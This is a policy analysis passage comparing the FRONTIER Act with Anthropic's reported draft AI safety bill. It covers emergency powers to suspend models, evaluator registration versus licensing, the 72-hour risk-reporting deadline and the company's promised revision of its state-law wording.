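The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposal have similar thresholds for harm and differ mostly in who must act first. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend a model at once and defend the decision later. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic's proposal would require the government to prove the imminent risk to a court before blocking the model. This would protect a company much better from a mistaken or political order. But if someone were using a model to attack a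 power grid, even a fast court case could take too long, and published weights would spread in hours.

Hashim claims that the proposal would leave the government worse off than it is now. This is plausible, because officials can already improvise with export controls, as they did with Fable 5. The FRONTIER Act would also limit such improvisation, but in return it would give the government a power it could use quickly.

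Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department instead of getting a licence, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell Commerce, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The FRONTIER Act sets the same deadline. Registration alone would do little to stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator, whereas an IVO could lose its licence for approving weak safeguards.

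Anthropic told Politico that the text reflected policies it had openly advocated since June. Stanciuc reports that after the backlash, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that part. A clearer clause on state laws would not address Hashim's objection, which is about how quickly the government could stop a model.
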